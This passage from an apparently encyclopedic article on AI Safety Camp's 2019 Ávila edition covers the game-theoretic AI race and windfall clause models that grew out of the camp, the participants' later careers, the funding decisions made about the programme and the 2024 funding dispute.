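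The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page describes a grant from later in 2019, for which the three team members and Paolo Bova applied. They planned to extend *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, using agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual decision-makers. One evaluator doubted that this method could yet produce useful findings about AI races. The camp model may have been an early version of the project, but nothing on record confirms this.

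In 2021 the group, by then called Modeling Cooperation, published equations in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack), which starts from the 2016 model. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

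In an example with e = 0.8, two firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. The rival's expected payoff is about s − 0.2 if it overtakes and 0.2 × s if it doesn't, so it does better by overtaking whenever s is above 0.25. The leader therefore has to limit its safety to 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

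The formula also explains why more information can make a race more dangerous, a surprising result from 2016. If two firms learn that they are almost level, both will cut safety to nearly nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by firms to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. The clause makes winning worth less relative to losing, so firms have less reason to cut corners. The effect depends on how much firms pledge and how they feel about the causes. Bova and colleagues measure that feeling on the same scale as enmity. The table applies their equations to the two firms above.

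| Share pledged | Dislike of the causes | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

In the second and third cases, a disaster becomes less likely, so both firms gain even though the winner gives away much of its prize. In the last case, the world is safer than with no clause, but the leader is worse off and would refuse to sign. The choice of causes therefore matters as much as the size of the pledge.

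Firms can also sign before they know who is ahead. If two firms' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, revealed to both only after signing, the 90% pledge with a dislike of 0.2 cuts the average risk of disaster from 59% to 9%. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities.

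Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Enforcement is harder, because a firm that wins such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. They assume in their equations that the winner pays.

The 2016 model also assumes that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) drops this assumption. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on Modeling Cooperation's notes for some derivations. When luck plays a larger part, firms gain less by cutting corners, and races are usually safer. Making capabilities public then often reduces the risk, since many firms learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile. The draft also allows for harm from the losers' AI systems, which makes races more dangerous. The windfall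 calculations above include neither change.

Modeling Cooperation later worked with Robert Trager, who co-wrote the draft, on a web app to explore another model, the Safety-Performance Tradeoff. According to Modeling Cooperation, the model comes from an August 2022 working paper by Trager, Bova and three others, and concerns how new safety knowledge changes developers' choices. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. This may not be enough, because a developer can use safer methods to go faster at the same level of risk. The main lesson, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Modeling AI Competition Dynamics for Better Governance*, is that technical progress on safety doesn't always reduce risk without effective governance.

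## What became of the participants, and what did organisers and funders conclude?

At least nine of the fifteen people on the list of outputs did related research after the Ávila camp, and six of them were still publishing on AI safety or AI governance two or more years later. It is much harder to tell how many would have done so without the camp. The organisers do not seem to have published a review of it. The fund that helped pay for the camp supported two more programmes in 2019, although its reviewer had seen little evidence of results.

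### Later careers

All three members of the modelling team applied to continue their work later in 2019, and the group carried on as Modeling Cooperation. Müller co-wrote the group's windfall clause paper in 2021, but it is unclear whether Tidmarsh and Kuznetsov were still members by then.

Kovařík came to AI safety from mathematics and game theory. In November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses donations to support work on catastrophic risks, gave him $43,000 for a year of research and visits to AI safety organisations. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper on how games change when one player can simulate another.

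Four more people published in the field years after the camp. Lindner was lead author of a 2023 paper on building neural networks with known inner workings, as test cases for interpretability methods. Cunningham led a 2023 paper that used sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Agrawal co-wrote a 2024 paper on using an understanding of how a small model works to prove how accurate it is. Finnveden co-wrote a 2025 report on how small groups could use AI to seize power. These are matches by name, so some may be the wrong person, though that is unlikely for a name as rare as Hoagy Cunningham.

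Nikulin is the ninth because of the follow-up paper on attention in Atari agents, though it came out in the same year as the camp. The later careers of the other six (Majha, Sarkar, Zagami, Kosch, Steuer and Gajdova) are unclear. Some may have left the field, and others may do unpublished safety work. Someone using the name SebK announced the camp planned for Toronto in 2020. This could be Sebastian Kosch, but that is unconfirmed.

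### How much of this was due to Ávila?

Lindner, Steuer and Sarkar had already been to the Prague camp. Lindner's team there studied agents whose reward signal is sometimes corrupted. They wrote software and then a paper, which they presented at the same August 2019 workshop where the Ávila team showed its wireheading poster, so Lindner was doing publishable safety research before Ávila. Steuer's Prague team had reached the final round of a grant competition, and Sarkar had worked on a benchmark for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It is therefore hard to tell which camp, if either, led to their later careers.

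The camp's effect on first-time participants is not much easier to judge. Kovařík, for example, stayed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Habryka (2019), who explained the $43,000 grant on the fund's behalf, based it on a good report from a researcher at the institute and did not mention the camp. The camp may have helped Kovařík get to Oxford, or he may have arranged the stay beforehand.

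The organisers recognise the problem. According to a note in the list of outputs, Remmelt Ellen thinks Adam Shimi, who took part in the fourth camp, would probably have written about as much without it.

A camp can also help people start careers sooner than they otherwise would have. Ariel Gil, whose organisation AI Standards Lab grew out of a later edition, guessed that without the project he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. AI Safety Camp used his comment for fundraising. A count of who is still in the field does not measure this benefit.

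### What the organisers changed

Apart from their unexplained remark about poor organisation, the organisers published no verdict on Ávila, but their plans changed soon afterwards. The application quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report describes a three-to-four-day workshop to choose projects and form teams, several weeks of online work, a six-to-seven-day retreat, and then mentoring. The organisers also told the fund that experienced alignment researchers would attend the workshop and that the event would be renamed the AI Safety Research Program.

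This plan would have dealt with old complaints about vague topics and too little expert advice. The change may have been a response to Ávila, but the application did not include a reason for it.

The move online is also unexplained. The fund called the Toronto camp the fifth, apparently counting the renamed programme as the fourth. But Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the programme for the consultancy Arb Research, report that the fourth, fifth and sixth editions in the organisers' later numbering all took place online. Most likely, the Toronto camp became the online fourth edition because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the renamed programme was no longer counted.

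Linsefors (2025) explains in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that teams interacted less once the camp went online. Activities meant to bring them together didn't help much, because most people were too busy with their own project and the rest of their lives.

The organisers explained their biggest change, which was to how projects and teams are formed. In the first five editions, including Ávila, participants chose the topics and formed the teams themselves, which Linsefors calls "kind of a mess". The process was hard to coordinate, and the members of some teams only superficially wanted the same thing. Since the eighth edition, in 2023, would-be research leads have proposed the projects. The organisers help them write a plan, applicants choose among the plans, and each lead picks a team. This also saves the organisers a lot of work on applications, so the programme can be much larger,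 but most participants no longer help to invent the projects.

Ávila participants were happier with team formation than those at either earlier camp. Linsefors did not help organise Ávila, so she may have had other editions mainly in mind, although Ellen, who did help organise it, commented on a draft of her post. Her account is compatible with the participants' satisfaction either way, since people can be happy with a team that took the organisers weeks of effort to put together, and a team can feel well matched until its members start work.

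### The 2019 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made three grants to the programme in 2019, totalling $95,000. The first, of $25,000, was for the Ávila camp. Based on the organisers' cost per participant, the camp cost about €21,000, so the grant was roughly enough to cover it.

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave his reasons in its *April 2019* (2019) report. He had heard broadly good things from past participants, Europe offered few other ways into alignment research, and the camp was cheap. But he was not sure he had seen significant results from the earlier camps. He also worried that the camp might become the field's main meeting place in Europe, which could do lasting damage if the quality was poor.

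His greatest fear was a serious personal conflict at the camp, since reviews of earlier camps suggested that conflicts had affected many participants. Nicole Ross, who worked on another grant programme and had considered funding the camp, warned that someone much more talented than the other participants might come away with a low opinion of AI safety.

The second grant, in August, was $41,000 for the renamed programme. Habryka was less certain about it than about any other grant he recommended that round. He had seen little evidence about the last two camps, Prague and Ávila, and the organisers reported that the Ávila projects were still in progress and had no public summary. He later found out that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School.

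Habryka's main concern was mentoring. All the Prague teams had produced something, but he found no sign that alignment researchers had commented on the work, much of which was code that takes a long time to review. The same may well have been true of most Ávila teams, though less so of the wireheading team, which had outside advice on its proposal. Habryka made the grant partly because the new format was meant to bring more contact with experts, and wrote that he would not fund another camp without a much closer look.

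Three months later the fund gave $29,000 for the Toronto camp. Habryka had by then contacted more past participants, whose replies were mostly positive, and had come to think that such events mattered more than he had assumed. The fund published a three-sentence explanation that does not discuss any research from Ávila. It supported the camps mostly because of what participants said about them and because of the lack of alternatives.

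### Arb's impact assessment

By January 2024 the organisers had run eight editions of the camp and were seeking funding again. They had paid Arb $10,000 for an outside assessment. In the published results, Holton and Yagudin concluded that the camp's most important product was new researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth to sixth camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had at least one publication afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-ups to it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. They estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

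They also sent a survey to participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about 10% of those surveyed. Four respondents considered the camp pivotal in their move to alignment research (another passage in the assessment gives the number as five), and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, it was pivotal for 1.6% of all participants.

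To find the cost per new researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and tried two budgets and two success rates.

| Annual budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Holton and Yagudin's headline figure of $12,000–30,000 comes from the two middle estimates, one combining the small budget with the low success rate and the other the large budget with the high rate. Spending more would not necessarily double the success rate, so the full range of $6,000–60,000 is a fairer summary. They compared the camp with grants for people learning AI safety skills, which cost the Long-Term Future Fund about $53,000 per person per year. The camp looks cheaper in all but the $60,000 estimate. They did not assess the quality of anyone's research.

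The assessment also has a conflict of interest, which Arb disclosed. Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp with friends in the community. Yagudin had commented on the Ávila team's wireheading work, and Leech is the assessment's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. Holton carried out the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

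None of the 101 careers came from Ávila. Some survey replies may have (two or three, if Ávila participants answered at the average rate), but the published results do not separate the editions. Holton and Yagudin's rate would predict one to three new researchers among the 28 people in Ávila, but there are good reasons not to apply it. Holton thought the early camps drew people who were already more interested in AI safety, so more of them would have joined the field anyway. On the other hand, one alumnus said the encouragement he got from his camp would work perhaps 20 times better in person than online.

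### The 2024 funding dispute

In January 2024 AI Safety Camp announced that its ninth edition might be its last. That edition had 130 participants and 26 projects, and Ellen and Linsefors were running it as volunteers. Some earlier grants had come from money linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. AI Safety Camp said in its funding appeal that it had frozen $255,000 in case it had to pay the money back. The $99,000 it had left could be spent only on participants' stipends.

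In the long online discussion that followed, one commenter suspected that funders had good reasons for saying no, and pointed to competition from MATS, a selective programme that pairs new researchers with well-known mentors. Linsefors replied that MATS could not take everyone worth training. The camp was part-time and online, so people with jobs could join, and some of its participants later got into MATS. This is a good answer to the charge that the camp is redundant, though it means accepting that the average participant is less accomplished.

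The same commenter found only two papers from 2022 or later among those the camp listed. An alumnus pointed out that the list had only eight papers in total, going back to 2018, so the rate had never been high. Linsefors argued that papers were the wrong measure, because most of the benefit comes from what people learn. A year later she ranked learning by doing as the camp's main benefit, followed by meeting collaborators and then the projects' direct results. Three months of part-time work is not long, and teams spend some of it getting to know each other.

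That makes sense for a training programme. It also means that weak projects are little evidence against the camp, so the case for funding depends heavily on evidence about careers, and Arb's numbers on careers are shaky. Another commenter doubted that any assessor would say something strongly negative about a paying client. Ellen agreed that the concern was valid and that readers should take the assessment "with a grain of salt".

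The commenter also questioned Ellen's judgement, because Ellen had repeatedly shared essays by Forrest Landry, who argues that advanced AI can never be kept safe. The commenter was about 90% sure that the essays were "crankery". Ellen answered that surface impressions were no way to test an unfamiliar argument, but admitted that some of the essays had not been ready to share. Linsefors said that she and Ellen chose projects separately, and that she had chosen most of those in the ninth edition.

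Habryka's criticism was the most relevant to funders, because he had reviewed an application for the 2023 edition. He was excited about only a small fraction of the research leads and recommended against a grant. He still felt "pretty good" about the fund's grants to past camps, but expected substantially less from those after 2021. Linsefors defended a looser standard in the same discussion. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a believable way of reducing risk and no large downside, because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had considered yet.

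The disagreement was over whether the later camps could be judged by the record of the early ones. Someone who trusts that record will see a cheap programme with successful alumni. Habryka thought the programme had changed too much for that, so he judged the new projects directly. The Ávila grant was among those he still felt good about, though he did not single it out.

### The programme in 2026

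During 2024 AI Safety Camp found enough money for back pay and for salaries for the tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. Research leads accepted 192 of 420 applicants, or 46%, compared with 58% for Ávila. Linsefors then stepped down as an organiser, partly because she gets restless running the same thing too many times. According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*, the programme received $200,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including $110,000 in matching money.

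The eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026, although the organisers had hoped in 2023 to bring back in-person camps if they raised enough money. AI Safety Camp said beforehand that anyone with a project idea and some research experience could apply to lead a team. The programme was still a familiar route into the field in December 2026, when Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* analysed its projects alongside those of the MATS, SPAR and Pivotal fellowships to see which topics new researchers were training in.
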